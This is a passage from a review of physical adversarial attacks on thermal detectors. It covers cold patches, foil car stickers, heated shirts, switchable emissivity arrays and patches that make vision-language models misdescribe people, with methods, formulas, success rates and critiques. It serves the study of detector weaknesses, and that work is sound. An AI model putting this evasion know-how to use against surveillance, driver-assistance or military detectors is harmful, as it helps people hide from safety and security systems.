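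Agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Hu co-wrote the studies on rectangles, curves, grids and geometric shapes, and both 2026 papers on cold patches. The studies of rectangles and geometric shapes trained their detectors on the same 710 thermal images and tested them on the same 301. The HOTCOLD researchers used 878 training images. All these detectors were first trained on much larger collections of ordinary photos, but a detector trained on so few thermal images of people may have weaknesses that a commercial one lacks.

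### One cold pattern for every wearer

Someone walking past a camera cannot rearrange the patches for every frame, so Hu and colleagues searched for one pattern that would work on all the people in a dataset. Zhu and colleagues had already optimised the bulb board and the aerogel clothing over many pedestrians, but Hu and colleagues class both as designs for single cases and call their own attack the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors. The new element is a universal pattern of cold patches found without access to the detector's internals.

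The pattern is a grid of 36 cells that the computer can switch on or off. Each edge between two grid corners is a Bézier curve, a smooth line that a third point pulls to one side:

point on the edge = (1 − t)² × P₀ + 2t(1 − t) × P₁ + t² × P₂

P₀ and P₂ are the grid corners, and t runs from 0 at one to 1 at the other. The search moves only P₁, at right angles to the edge, so one number sets each edge's curve. A limit on this movement prevents neighbouring edges from crossing. During the search, the computer also warps the pattern to imitate folds in cloth and varies its size and position.

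Hu and colleagues chose smooth, low-frequency shapes, in which brightness changes gradually from point to point, because they expected these to survive thermal imaging. Heat spreads sideways through cloth, and thermal cameras have relatively few pixels, so fine, high-frequency detail blurs or disappears before the detector receives the image. A pattern that depends on such detail may therefore work in a computer simulation but fail when printed on a coat.

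This argument makes physical sense, but the experiments test it only indirectly. In digital tests against YOLOv3, patterns with straight edges had an ASR of 52.2% and patterns with Bézier edges 62.4%. These percentages are consistent with hiding 82 and 98 people out of 157. More complex Bézier curves, which are also smooth, reached only 39 to 47%, but those percentages match a test set of 143 people, so they may not be comparable. A direct test would film both straight and curved patterns and compare how much of their effect they lose. Zhu and colleagues' coat hid its wearers in nearly 80% of cases with square patches, so straight edges can also work on film.

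The choice of search method made even less difference. Of the same 157 people, the particle swarm would have hidden 98, differential evolution 97 and random search 87. Random search tried many random patterns and kept the best, which makes it a stronger baseline than a single random pattern.

The researchers optimised a separate pattern for each combination of detector and dataset, 45 in all. The average ASR across the nine detectors ranged from 53% to 78%, depending on the dataset. Individual rates ran from 13% for DETR, a transformer-based detector, to 97% for Mask R-CNN. A pattern made for YOLOv3 transferred well to Faster R-CNN (60.2%) but poorly to DETR (14.3%). On four other datasets, the same pattern hid 34 to 77% of people from YOLOv3. The pattern is therefore universal across people in a dataset, but much less so across detectors.

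The physical test used 232 images and only YOLOv3. The ASR was 100% from 4.8 to 6 metres and fell to 85.3% at 8.4 metres. Hu and colleagues give an overall rate of 92.59%, but their results for the seven distances average about 95%, whether or not they are weighted by number of images. Both figures are far above the 62.4% from the digital test, even though the simulated patches were completely black and real ones have less contrast. The filmed scenes were probably easier for the attacker than the street images. Hu and colleagues do not report physical results for a random or plain cold pattern, or the number of people who wore the patches. That number is important because the pattern is meant to suit everyone.

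### How long the cold lasts

Cold patches should keep working in the warm weather that makes an insulated pattern fade, because a cold patch replaces the warm skin under the cloth with something cooler. In the simplified heat-flow model used for the aerogel clothing, the temperature difference on the outside of the garment is:

contrast = (T_skin − T_patch) × R_air / (R_air + R_clothing)

The formula no longer includes air temperature, so with the skin at 34 °C, a patch at 24 °C and the thin coat from the earlier example, the contrast is about 7 °C in any weather. It falls to 3.5 °C when the patch warms to 29 °C and to zero when it reaches 34 °C. The patch would probably warm faster in hot weather.

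Thick clothing also weakens the pattern. If the garment's thermal resistance is 0.30 instead of 0.05 square metre kelvins per watt, the same fresh patch produces a contrast of only about 3 °C. An extra garment made little difference in the HOTCOLD images, but a winter jacket might weaken the pattern.

The researchers say the cooling products in these studies stay at about 24 °C for between four and ten hours. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' aerogel study, the papers do not report how the ASR changes over that time. A patch could also slip or lose contact with the body before it warms up.

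### Misleading models that describe infrared images

A vision-language model produces text about an image, such as a caption or the answer to a question. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a cold patch to make such models misdescribe people in infrared images. They tested classification, captioning and question answering but not detectors, and the patch is not meant to hide the wearer.

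These models have an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers much as a face recognition network does. The language part works from those numbers, so a patch that disturbs the encoder can spoil every kind of output. The researchers collected the numbers for images that the model correctly recognised as people, calculated the average, and identified the main ways in which the images differed from it, for example because of pose or distance. The search then looked for a patch that moved images away from the average in unusual directions:

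score = (distance from the average)² − (part of that distance in the usual directions)²

If a patched image lies 5 units from the average, and its component along the usual directions is 3 units long, the score is 5² − 3² = 16. A second term rewards patches that change which images the encoder treats as similar. The patch is again a grid of curved lines, and the researchers searched for it with a form of differential evolution.

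The first test used 300 images of people and counted any label other than "person" as a success:

| Image encoder | New patch | Best of three earlier designs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.3% | 22.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.7% | 34.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.0% | 27.7% |
| Meta-CLIP | 34.3% | 20.7% |

With the patch, the models labelled people as zebras, giraffes and elephants. A random grid of the same kind fooled OpenAI CLIP in only 5.3% of cases, so the arrangement mattered much more here than in most of the detector studies. Another team had generated the 300 images from ordinary photos, but the same patch fooled OpenAI CLIP in 93 to 100% of cases on four other infrared datasets, so the result does not depend on the generated images.

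The patch degraded captions and answers less than labels. GPT-5 scored captions from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the image. Captions from six models scored 63 to 73 without the patch and 15 to 20 points lower with it. The share of questions answered correctly fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5, for example, answered 68% correctly without the patch and 51% with it. The earlier designs also reduced these scores, usually by less than 12 points.

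In the physical test, a person wore the cold patch under an outer garment. The label was wrong in 70.8% of frames indoors, at 6 to 11 metres, and in 74.0% outdoors, at 8 to 13 metres. Each figure comes from about 80 to 90 seconds of footage, sampled three times a second. Hu and colleagues give no error rate for the same person without the patch, and a person 12 metres from a low-resolution camera may be hard to classify anyway. They show some wrong captions and answers from the filmed scenes but report a success rate only for labels.

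The attacker needs the encoder's numerical output for each test image, but not the model's internal weights. A service that returns only text would not provide this output. An attacker could use a similar public encoder instead, but patches did not transfer reliably between encoders. A patch made for OpenAI CLIP fooled Meta-CLIP in 51% of cases and the other two encoders in about 14%. The attack would be most likely to work against a product built on a public encoder that the attacker can identify and download. Several of the tested models are built on such encoders.

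## Foil stickers that hide cars from thermal detectors

Insulated coats and cold patches rely on the steady warmth of the human body. A car's temperature varies much more, from part to part and from hour to hour. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, the Tsinghua group behind the aerogel clothing used pieces of thin aluminium film to hide two Mercedes-Benz A200L cars from a thermal detector in 91.49% of images. The film changes the emissivity of the car's surface rather than its temperature.

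### A car as a thermal target

A car's exhaust system can reach about 450 °C at full engine power, while the doors stay close to air temperature. The exhaust is mostly out of sight, but its heat reflects off the road, creating a warm glow under the car. The engine also warms the bonnet from below. Tyres and brakes heat up only when the car is driving, so a car idling in a car park looks different from one that has just left a motorway.

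Weather also affects how a car appears in a thermal image. The software in ThermoAnalytics' *EO/IR Sensor Simulation* calculates a vehicle's temperature from sunlight, radiation from the sky, and the heat of its engine, drivetrain and electronics. A dark roof can become much hotter than the air on a sunny afternoon, then cool below air temperature on a clear night.

Thermal cameras cannot see through car windows, as Infiniti Optics' *Thermal Infrared Imaging (FLIR) Explained* points out, because glass emits its own heat and partly reflects heat from elsewhere. A sloping windscreen often looks dark because it reflects the cold sky.

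A car's large metal panels help an attacker because they don't fold or stretch, so a sticker keeps its shape, but covering every side is difficult. According to the Tsinghua group, earlier thermal attacks on vehicles, including the 2023 insulating patches, used only model cars and worked only within about 30 degrees of one direction.

### Why foil looks cold on a warm panel

The foil is only 0.08 millimetres thick and lies flat on the car's panel, so it soon reaches the panel's temperature. But its emissivity is about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the car's surface, so most of the radiation the camera receives from the foil is reflected.

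How cold it looks depends on what it reflects. The equation for emitted and reflected radiation gives these approximate apparent temperatures for a warm bonnet and a cooler one. The clear sky in this example radiates as much as a surface at −20 °C:

| Real temperature of the panel | Reflected surroundings | Car surface | Foil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | Garage at 25 °C | 45.5 °C | 27.8 °C | 17.7 °C |
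| 30 °C | Garage at 25 °C | 29.0 °C | 25.5 °C | 3.5 °C |
| 50 °C | Clear sky | 39.4 °C | −10.1 °C | 49.5 °C |
| 30 °C | Clear sky | 21.9 °C | −13.6 °C | 35.5 °C |

Foil on a roof or bonnet can reflect the sky, but foil on a door mostly reflects the road, buildings and other cars. If the door faces a sun-heated wall, the foil contrasts less with the paint around it, and if the wall is warmer than the door, the foil looks warmer than the paint.

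### Outlines from the shadow of a 3D shape

To simulate the car, the researchers unfolded the surface of a 3D model and covered it with thermal photographs of a real A200L with its engine running. They later used the same method for the aerogel coat.

Each sticker appears as a uniform dark area, so the computer only has to find its outline and position. The researchers take the outline from the silhouette of a 3D mesh, a closed shape made of many small flat faces. The computer deforms and rotates the mesh, then fills its silhouette with the grey level of foil. A connected mesh always has a connected silhouette, so the sticker can't split into pieces. Methods that adjust a flat outline directly need extra rules to prevent splits or crossing edges, and the researchers argue that these rules exclude some effective shapes.

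If the computer could move every corner of the mesh freely, the shape would grow spikes and its shadow would be hard to cut out. The computer therefore moves a set of control points, and each corner follows them according to a weighted average:

shift of a corner = a × shift of control point 1 + b × shift of control point 2 + …

Suppose a corner depends on two control points with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the points move 4 and 1 units in the same direction, the corner moves 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 units. Neighbouring corners have similar weights, so they move by similar amounts and the surface stays smooth.

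The computer then minimises a score that combines the attack with the smoothness of the shape:

score = detector's confidence + penalties for sharp bends, long edges, unevenness and distance from a sphere

The penalty for a bend is 1 − cos(angle), where the angle is the change in direction between two neighbouring faces. The penalty is 0 if the surface is flat and 1 if the faces meet at a right angle.

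The researchers optimised five stickers together, with white-box access to the detector Faster R-CNN. They rendered the car from many directions and distances. They also used expectation over transformation to allow for errors in cutting and placing the stickers and for changes in the stickers' temperature.

In simulation, the stickers hid the car in 96.31% of cases. Two earlier methods that optimise flat shapes reached 14.97% and 20.06% on the same car, about the same as randomly shaped stickers (18.26%). The researchers attribute the difference to the larger range of shapes that a 3D mesh allows. But the earlier methods fit a patch to a single image, so they were likely to fail when the car was viewed from other directions. A fairer test would optimise flat shapes over the same views of the car, but the researchers do not report one.

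### Two parked cars

The group first tried the stickers on 1:24 scale models, which they heated with hot water to imitate a running engine. They then filmed one black and one white A200L in open-air and underground car parks on a sunny day of about 25 °C. They recorded 30 videos of about two minutes each and took 3,688 images from them. The detector missed the car in these shares of images:

| Stickers | Model cars | Real cars, engine running | Real cars, engine off for an hour |
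|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.08% | 0.66% | 1.86% |
| Foil in random shapes | 35.37% | 6.21% | 5.72% |
| Optimised foil | 84.86% | 91.49% | 88.42% |

Random stickers made of the same foil had little effect on the real cars, so the optimised stickers worked because of their shapes and positions. The model cars were a poor substitute for real ones, since the detector missed almost a fifth of them even without stickers.

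The researchers suggest that the attack weakened slightly with the engine off because the pattern became less clear. The foil and paint temperatures in the table support this explanation. Based on those temperatures, a cool car in an underground garage would probably be the hardest to hide, but the researchers do not give separate results for the garage and the open air.

The evidence in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* comes from two parked cars of the same model, with warm engines, in one kind of weather. The researchers tested the stickers against the same detector they had used to design them. The paper reports no test on a moving car, whose tyres and brakes would also be hot, or on a production driver-assistance system.

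### Angles, distances and other detectors

The simulation covered the full circle around the car and every height from ground level to directly overhead. The success rate stayed above 80% for most angles and distances. It dropped at horizontal angles of 0 and 180 degrees and at a distance of two metres, perhaps because the detector's training images contained many similar views.

The test on real cars did not cover views from high above, because the camera stood on a tripod between one and two metres tall. From three metres away, a camera two metres high points down at the middle of a car at only about 23 degrees. The evidence for steeper angles comes from the simulation and from model cars on a turntable.

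The simulations only covered distances up to eight metres. That may be enough for a camera at a car park barrier, but a driver-assistance system has to detect a stationary car from much further away to stop in time.

The group also tested the stickers on six detectors that they had not used in the optimisation, but only in simulation:

| Detector | No stickers | Random shapes | Optimised stickers |
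|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 4.49% | 17.07% | 86.83% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 18.86% | 23.95% | 73.35% |
| Libra R-CNN | 16.47% | 28.74% | 79.04% |
| SSD | 15.27% | 45.81% | 95.80% |
| YOLOv3 | 25.15% | 50.00% | 86.52% |
| Deformable DETR | 12.28% | 23.65% | 83.83% |

The stickers transferred between detectors better than most thermal attacks on people have. Cascade R-CNN and Libra R-CNN build on Faster R-CNN, but Deformable DETR has a quite different design, and the stickers still hid the car from it in most cases. With YOLOv3 and SSD, however, random foil alone hid the car about half the time, so the stickers' results on those two detectors need to be compared with that control.

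### Sun-heated patterns seen from drones

A drone sees mainly a car's roof and bonnet. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, put a printed foam board on the roof to hide the car from detectors that use both a visible and a thermal camera. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so the print also creates a pattern of warm and cool areas. The researchers describe the effect with this formula:

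T_surface = (α × G / (ε × σ) + T_air⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight that the surface absorbs, and G is the strength of the sunlight. In sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, with air at 25 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, a black surface (α = 0.9) would reach 112 °C and a white one (α = 0.2) 51 °C. Real boards stay much cooler because the air carries heat away, which the formula ignores.

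The error does not affect the pattern's design, because the researchers measured the colours' thermal brightness instead of calculating it. They photographed printed colours with both cameras and trained a small neural network to predict each colour's thermal brightness. They could then optimise the visible and thermal patterns together. Without this network, the attack's success rate against YOLOv5 in digital tests on thermal images fell from 73.8% to 20.7%.

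In the physical tests, the team filmed 1.2-metre boards from drones. They report that the attack worked from all sides at distances of roughly 10 to 100 metres, as long as the angle between the board and the camera was no more than about 50 to 60 degrees. They do not report a success rate for each distance or angle.

In what Long and colleagues describe as a real-world test, the optimised board succeeded in 75.6% of cases in thermal images, compared with 5 to 11% for single-colour boards. Its success rate in visible images, 71.5%, is the same as their digital result for YOLOv5 on their own drone dataset, so it is unclear how much of the comparison they filmed.

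The pattern needs daylight because its colours don't absorb different amounts of heat after dark. The researchers say it works in both sunny and cloudy weather, since some solar radiation always gets through. Foil has the advantage that it can also reflect a cold sky at night.

### Aerial attacks that exist only on a computer

Huang and colleagues combined materials of different emissivity, including aluminium and ceramics, in a round patch divided like a dartboard. On drone images of vehicles, the patch hid 64 to 82% of targets, depending on the detector. In simulated snow, desert and city scenes, it hid 54 to 59%, compared with about 1% for a random patch. Their simulation leaves out reflected heat, so these rates may not hold for a real metal patch on a roof, which would look very different under a clear sky than in a covered car park.

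*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (2025) describes a quicker way to build a thermal model of a car, without unfolding a 3D model and pasting photographs onto it by hand. The researchers filmed a real vehicle with an infrared camera on a drone and used a computer to reconstruct it as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. The computer then darkened parts of the vehicle until a detector failed. The researchers suggest using aerogel to create these dark, cold areas on a real car. They show only computer-generated examples and give no success rate for thermal images.

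Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked detectors that combine visible and thermal images by making the car appear in a slightly different place in each. They also used a patch that resembles rust or dried mud. To shift the car, they digitally cut it out of the thermal image, filled the gap and pasted it back up to 48 pixels away horizontally and vertically. Against a detector called COMO, the patch alone succeeded in 44.2% of cases on drone images, and adding the shift raised the success rate to 60.2%.

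A patch on a car cannot shift the car's thermal image. The researchers say the shift represents the mismatch between two cameras filming a moving scene with different exposure times or frame rates. An attacker would have to wait for such a mismatch or tamper with the images, so the higher rate does not show what a real patch could achieve.

### Vehicles in motion

van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used video of moving vehicles, but they altered the images rather than the vehicles. The footage showed military and civilian vehicles driving in circles at about 16 km/h, 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras. It included mid-wave infrared, which has shorter wavelengths than the thermal band of most other studies, usually about 3 to 5 micrometres.

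The researchers added a faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. They optimised it on daytime infrared footage at 1,500 metres and tested it at the other distances, where it reduced average precision from 55% to 7%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. This attack requires access to the camera or its video stream, which a sticker does not.

In tests by van Lier and colleagues, patterns made for one time of day worked poorly at another. A daytime pattern reduced average precision by 97% on daytime footage of vehicles not used to optimise it, but by only 39% at night. The researchers had trained a separate detector for each kind of footage, so the weaker effect at night may reflect the change of detector as well as the vehicles' different heat patterns. Stickers could have a similar problem on a car that has cooled overnight, and the one-hour test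 with the engine off does not rule this out.

Self-driving companies such as Zoox and Nuro have fitted thermal cameras to their vehicles, so foil stickers on a moving car could affect road safety. But foil does not hide a car from radar, and a colour camera would still show the car and its silver stickers. The stickers are a greater threat to a system that relies on a thermal camera alone, such as one watching an unlit car park.

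## Surfaces that change their thermal pattern on command

A patch of foil and tape works best against the background a computer optimised it for. Chen and colleagues designed one for open country, where it hid the wearer in 91% of cases, but it worked in only 31% of cases in a city. The wearer also can't switch off a fixed patch when they want to look ordinary.

Three teams have built surfaces that can change their thermal pattern: a board of electric coolers, a T-shirt with heating pads, and an array of cells that change their emissivity. The light bulbs and carbon heaters in the earlier Tsinghua designs also ran on electricity, but each design produced only one pattern.

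### A board of electric coolers

*AdvDisplay* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a display built from thermoelectric coolers, thin plates that move heat from one face to the other when current flows through them. Reversing the current reverses the heat flow, so the same face can become cold or hot. An earlier thermal display, described in *A Dynamic Thermal IR Display for Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Bendelac, Manville and colleagues, 2021), used resistors, which can only heat.

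The display has 81 coolers in a nine-by-nine grid about 36 centimetres wide, and each can hold any temperature from 20 to 50 °C. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller sets the current according to a standard rule:

drive = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

P, I and D are fixed weights, and the error is the target temperature minus the measured one. If the target is 40 °C and the unit is at 36 °C, the error is 4 °C and the first term heats the unit strongly. This term shrinks as the unit warms up, so on its own it would leave the unit slightly too cool. The second term keeps growing until the error is gone, and the third slows the approach to prevent overshoot.

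To choose the 81 temperatures, the computer minimises a score with three parts:

score = detector's confidence + λ₁ × heat spread + λ₂ × power

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms, heat spread and power, count. Heat flows between neighbouring units and blurs the pattern, and it flows faster when their temperatures differ more, so the heat-spread term compares each unit with two of its neighbours. A unit at 30 °C with neighbours at 33 and 34 °C adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the total. The power term adds up how much each unit's temperature differs from the air temperature. In a room at 25 °C, a unit at 40 °C adds 15 and one at 30 °C adds 5, because holding the hotter unit steady takes about three times as much power.

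The search needs only the detector's confidence scores. It draws random sets of temperatures from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best ones, and then shifts and stretches the distribution towards them. These are the digital results against YOLOv5:

| Parts of the score | Attack success rate | Heat spread, relative | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 59.6% | 0.412 | 253.8 W |
| Confidence and heat spread | 56.7% | 0.187 | 267.6 W |
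| All three | 48.2% | 0.221 | 196.2 W |

The two extra terms roughly halved the heat spread and cut power use by 23%, but they lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. Random temperatures on the same grid hid 29.6% of people, so the final pattern's advantage over random temperatures is fairly small. Li and colleagues expected the smoother pattern to lose less of its effect on a real board, but they report no filmed test of the unsmoothed one.

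The detector missed a volunteer holding the display in 96.1% of cases at two metres from the camera and in about 42% at five metres. The camera recorded only 160 by 120 pixels, the same resolution as in the HOTCOLD Block tests, where the attack's success rate also fell sharply beyond two metres. Moving outdoors lowered the display's success rate by 12.1%.

The detector found a second volunteer who stood in front of the camera with empty hands. This shows that the detector was working, but not how much of the 96.1% came from holding any board that size in front of the body. A blank board, like the one in the light-bulb experiment, would have been a better control.

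The display draws 196 watts, which makes it hard to carry. A 100 watt-hour battery, about the largest airlines allow without special approval, would run it for half an hour. All of that power ends up as heat, roughly twice what a resting person gives off, and a thermal camera behind the board might record it clearly.

Li and colleagues do not report how quickly the display settles on a new pattern, but similar devices take a few seconds. Hou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermoelectric device for active thermal concealment, deception and messaging*, measured a response time of 2.7 seconds and a recovery time of 2.0 seconds on a small 48-pixel panel. The review *Cross‐scale Material‐Structure Synergy for 2D Metamaterials* gives 3 to 5 seconds for another team's array of 100 coolers. The coolers in AdvDisplay are larger than Hou's pixels and may be slower.

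Keeping a surface cold is harder than cooling it, because the heat taken from the front collects at the back and leaks through again. The panel by Hou and colleagues, with a covering film, held a 4.5 °C temperature drop for only 4 seconds. A metal heat sink on the back extended this to 23 seconds but increased the panel's weight from 32 to 93 grams.

### A shirt that heats up and changes colour

The heated shirt by Long and colleagues targets both visible and thermal cameras at once. It looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches on thin heating pads inside it. The pads create warm shapes in the thermal image, and their heat turns a black dye on the surface transparent, revealing a printed colour pattern.

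The dye consists of tiny capsules containing two colour-forming chemicals and a solvent. While the solvent is solid, the chemicals bond and look black. When the solvent melts, the bond breaks and the colour disappears. The dye starts to fade at 28 °C and is clear at 32 °C. In the test, the pattern began to appear after 30 seconds of heating and was complete within 50 seconds.

A computer designed the pattern in two stages. It first changed the corners of a polygon to find the shape that hid the most people from a thermal detector, and this became the shape of the heating pads. It then kept the shape fixed and optimised the colours inside it against a visible-light detector, using expectation over transformation. The digital success rates were much higher in infrared:

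| Detector | Visible light, INRIA dataset | Infrared, LLVIP dataset |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 80.2% |

The visible results are still better than those of an earlier printed patch, which reached 25 to 35% in the same test. But a system with both cameras misses the wearer only if both detectors fail, so the shirt can't hide people from it more often than the weaker result, which is about half the time on these figures.

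Long and colleagues nevertheless report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings. They filmed the shirt in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street, using the ten patterns that did best in digital tests. That selection could explain part of the improvement. The paper shows example images from these places but does not give success rates by place or camera, or the number of wearers or frames. The examples suggest that the shirt works within 35 degrees of the front and up to 30 metres away. Beyond that distance, the printed pattern becomes too small and blurred to affect the visible-light detector.

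The dye's clearing temperature is close to the normal temperature of clothing. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the surface of ordinary shirts averaged 29.5 °C in a room at 22 to 23 °C, which is warm enough for the dye to start fading. Black cloth in sunshine could easily exceed 32 °C and show the pattern before the wearer wants it. The dye also needs to cool about 3 °C below its clearing temperature before the colour returns, so the shirt might stay partly transparent after the wearer switches it off. Long and colleagues note that a different solvent would change the clearing temperature. They do not report how long the shirt takes to turn black again.

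The thermal pattern has a similar problem. A pad at 32 °C would be only 2.5 °C warmer than the shirts in Lee's experiment. Running the pads at their maximum of 70 °C would give much stronger contrast, but that could be too hot for something worn close to the skin.

### Changing emissivity without changing temperature

Foil looks cold because of its low emissivity, but that emissivity is fixed. In some materials, a voltage can change it.

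In *Graphene Based Adaptive Thermal Camouflage*, Salihoglu, Uzlu and colleagues (2018) applied up to 3.5 volts to a stack of about a hundred layers of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The voltage pushed ions from a liquid salt between the layers, which gave the graphene more mobile charge. This made it reflect more infrared, and its emissivity fell from 0.76 to 0.33. *Multispectral metal-based electro-optical metadevices with infrared reversible tunability and microwave scattering reduction* describes a panel on which one voltage deposits a thin copper film and another dissolves it. As the film grew, the panel's apparent temperature fell, even though a hot plate held its actual temperature at 50 °C.

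As with foil, a lower emissivity makes no difference if the object is as warm as its surroundings, and it makes the object look warmer if it is colder than they are. Salihoglu and colleagues confirmed both effects.

Chen and colleagues used this approach in AdvDyn, a six-by-four grid of cells. A voltage changes each cell's emissivity by 0.32. According to the equation for emitted and reflected radiation, a cell at 30 °C in surroundings at 22 °C would change its apparent temperature by about 2.5 °C, which agrees with the measured 2 to 3 °C. In surroundings at 10 °C, the change would be about 6 °C. In surroundings at 35 °C, the pattern would reverse, and the cells meant to look cold would appear about 1.6 °C warmer than the others.

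Other materials could provide more contrast. *Metamaterial-inspired infrared electrochromic* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists a change of 0.5 for a graphene device and 0.71 for one that uses silver.

### Making a person resemble the background

Most of the attacks described so far lower the detector's confidence directly. Chen and colleagues instead targeted the features, the lists of numbers that a detector calculates for each part of an image before it draws any boxes. They wanted the features of a person wearing the patch to resemble those of the background and to differ from those of the same person without it. Their loss has one term for each aim, which can be written as:

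loss = −log(1 − distance from background) − log(distance from original person)

Both distances run from 0 to 1, and the computer averages each term over many pairs of positions in the image. If the patched person starts at a distance of 0.8 from the background and 0.2 from the original, the loss is 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22. If a better pattern reverses the two distances, the loss falls to 0.22 + 0.22, or about 0.45. Chen and colleagues call these quantities similarities, but the formulas achieve the stated aims only if the quantities are distances.

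The computer also has to choose between two states for each cell, and a plain on-off choice gives it no gradient to follow. It therefore stores a probability p that the cell is on and sharpens it:

state = p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ))

With τ set to 0.1, a probability of 0.6 becomes a state of 0.98, almost fully on. The full method, called Gumbel-Softmax, adds random noise before this step so that the search tries both states. The computer then rounds the result to 0 or 1 when it draws the patch, but ignores the rounding when it calculates how to adjust p. The optimised pattern therefore never depends on a shade of grey that the cells cannot produce.

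The simulation also adds more noise in cluttered scenes and more blur for distant people. It finds the shoulders and hips in each image and fits the patch to the body's position.

In digital tests against YOLOv5, the detector used in the optimisation, the attack succeeded in 95.59% of cases on the team's own images and 81.18% on a public set of street images. The same pattern reached 85.83% against RetinaNet but only 49.54% against DETR and 23.95% against YOLOv8, so targeting the features did not make it transfer reliably to other detectors.

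### Switching between open country and the city

Chen and colleagues think backgrounds matter because detectors respond to different details in different places. Cities contain long straight edges, while vegetation has fine, irregular texture. They designed one pattern for each setting, made both from foil and tape, and then showed simpler versions on the electronic array. These are the success rates in the filmed tests:

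| Pattern | Foil and tape, country | Foil and tape, city | Array, country | Array, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.42% | 52.78% | – | – |
| Designed for country | 91.18% | 31.03% | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Designed for city | 68.57% | 80.43% | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The paper's best-known figures come from patches made of foil and tape, not from the array. The 76.55% reported for static patches is the general patch's average across the country, the city and an indoor test, and its indoor result was 94.45%. The abstract gives a maximum of 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the corresponding figure in the table is 91.18%, for a fixed patch in the setting it was designed for.

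The array did little better than a single fixed patch. With the right pattern for each place, it succeeded in 82.35% of cases in the country and 56.25% in the city, while the general foil patch succeeded in 82.42% and 52.78%. The array's percentages could come from as few as 51 images in the country and 48 in the city, so small differences mean little.

The array was probably less effective because it has a coarser grid and weaker contrast than the foil patches. Its grid is six by four rather than eight by six, and in digital tests the coarser grid lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points. In the same 22 °C surroundings, foil and a high-emissivity material such as ceramic would differ by more than 6 °C, a larger difference than the array produces. Lower contrast also reduced the success rate in the digital tests, from 82% with black areas in the pattern to 35% with areas only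 slightly darker than the background.

Chen and colleagues say that switching patterns raises the array's success rate by 13 to 15%, but this compares the right pattern with the wrong one in each place. The gain would be smaller for someone who spent equal time in both places, with an average success rate of 69% when switching and 62% when keeping either pattern throughout.

The system also cannot yet choose a pattern automatically. A person has to decide when to switch, because the researchers left automatic recognition of the surroundings to future work.

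### Speed, power and sharp edges

Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues give a switching time, and Chen and colleagues give no power figure either. Related devices provide a rough guide:

| | AdvDisplay | Heated shirt | AdvDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Temperature | Temperature and colour | Emissivity |
| Time to change | 2 to 5 s in similar arrays | Up to 50 s to switch on | 0.1 s to several seconds in similar devices |
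| Power | 196 W | Up to 0.4 W per cm² of pad | Low in similar devices |
| Edges between areas | Blurred by heat flow | Blurred by heat flow | Sharp |
| Appearance to people | A board held in front of the body | Black shirt, then a colour pattern | A panel of 24 cells |

In the graphene measurements, single pixels switched in 0.1 seconds and a cold object could look warmer. This contradicts Hou and colleagues, who argue that emissivity control takes minutes and works only when the surroundings are colder than the object. Devices that deposit metal are slower. They take several seconds and wear out after a limited number of changes, according to Sansone, Loffredo and colleagues (2024) in *Recent Advances in Graphene Adaptive Thermal Camouflage Devices*.

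However, Hou and colleagues are right that temperature control works in a wider range of conditions. Their panel could reach temperatures from about 19 °C below room temperature to 85 °C above it, so it could create contrast even if everything around it were at skin temperature. But temperature control needs constant power. An emissivity device needs power mainly while it changes, because it can hold its state afterwards, according to *Recent advances in electrochromic materials and devices for camouflage applications* (2023).

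Emissivity control also keeps the pattern sharp, because neighbouring cells can have the same real temperature and no heat then flows between them to blur the edge. Salihoglu and colleagues found almost no interference between pixels two centimetres wide and expected the same for pixels of a few millimetres. Hou and colleagues added a film to their thermoelectric panel to soften the boundaries and help it blend into a uniform background, but a pattern meant to confuse a detector usually needs sharp boundaries.

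None of the three teams tested whether people notice its device. Only the shirt resembles normal clothing, and only while it is off. Chen and colleagues list the lack of coordination with visible light as a limitation of their array.

### Privacy and the battlefield

Long and colleagues present their shirt as protection against surveillance. They cite an estimate that about 78 countries use AI surveillance, and argue that most lack effective rules for it. Several members of Long's team work at the Defense Innovation Institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science, which helped fund the research. Most of Chen's team works at China's National University of Defense Technology, and their stated aim is to help military assets survive on the battlefield. Li and colleagues, at the civilian Xidian University, mainly wanted a reusable device, so that an attacker whose pattern fails can load a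 new one instead of making another patch.

The shirt looks ordinary until the wearer needs the pattern, which suits a protester better than a soldier. But the wearer has to know about a camera almost a minute in advance, and the pattern then attracts the attention of anyone nearby. A military vehicle could easily supply the 196 watts that make the cooler display impractical for a person to carry, though all three teams tested their devices only on people.

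## Clothing that hides people from paired visible and thermal cameras

Most of the attacks described so far target one kind of camera, so a second kind should expose them. A printed pattern largely disappears in a thermal image, and aerogel hidden inside a coat doesn't change a colour image. Operators pair the two cameras mainly to see people by day and by night, but pairing also gives some protection against attacks on either camera. The amount of protection depends on how the software combines the images.

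### Four ways of combining two cameras

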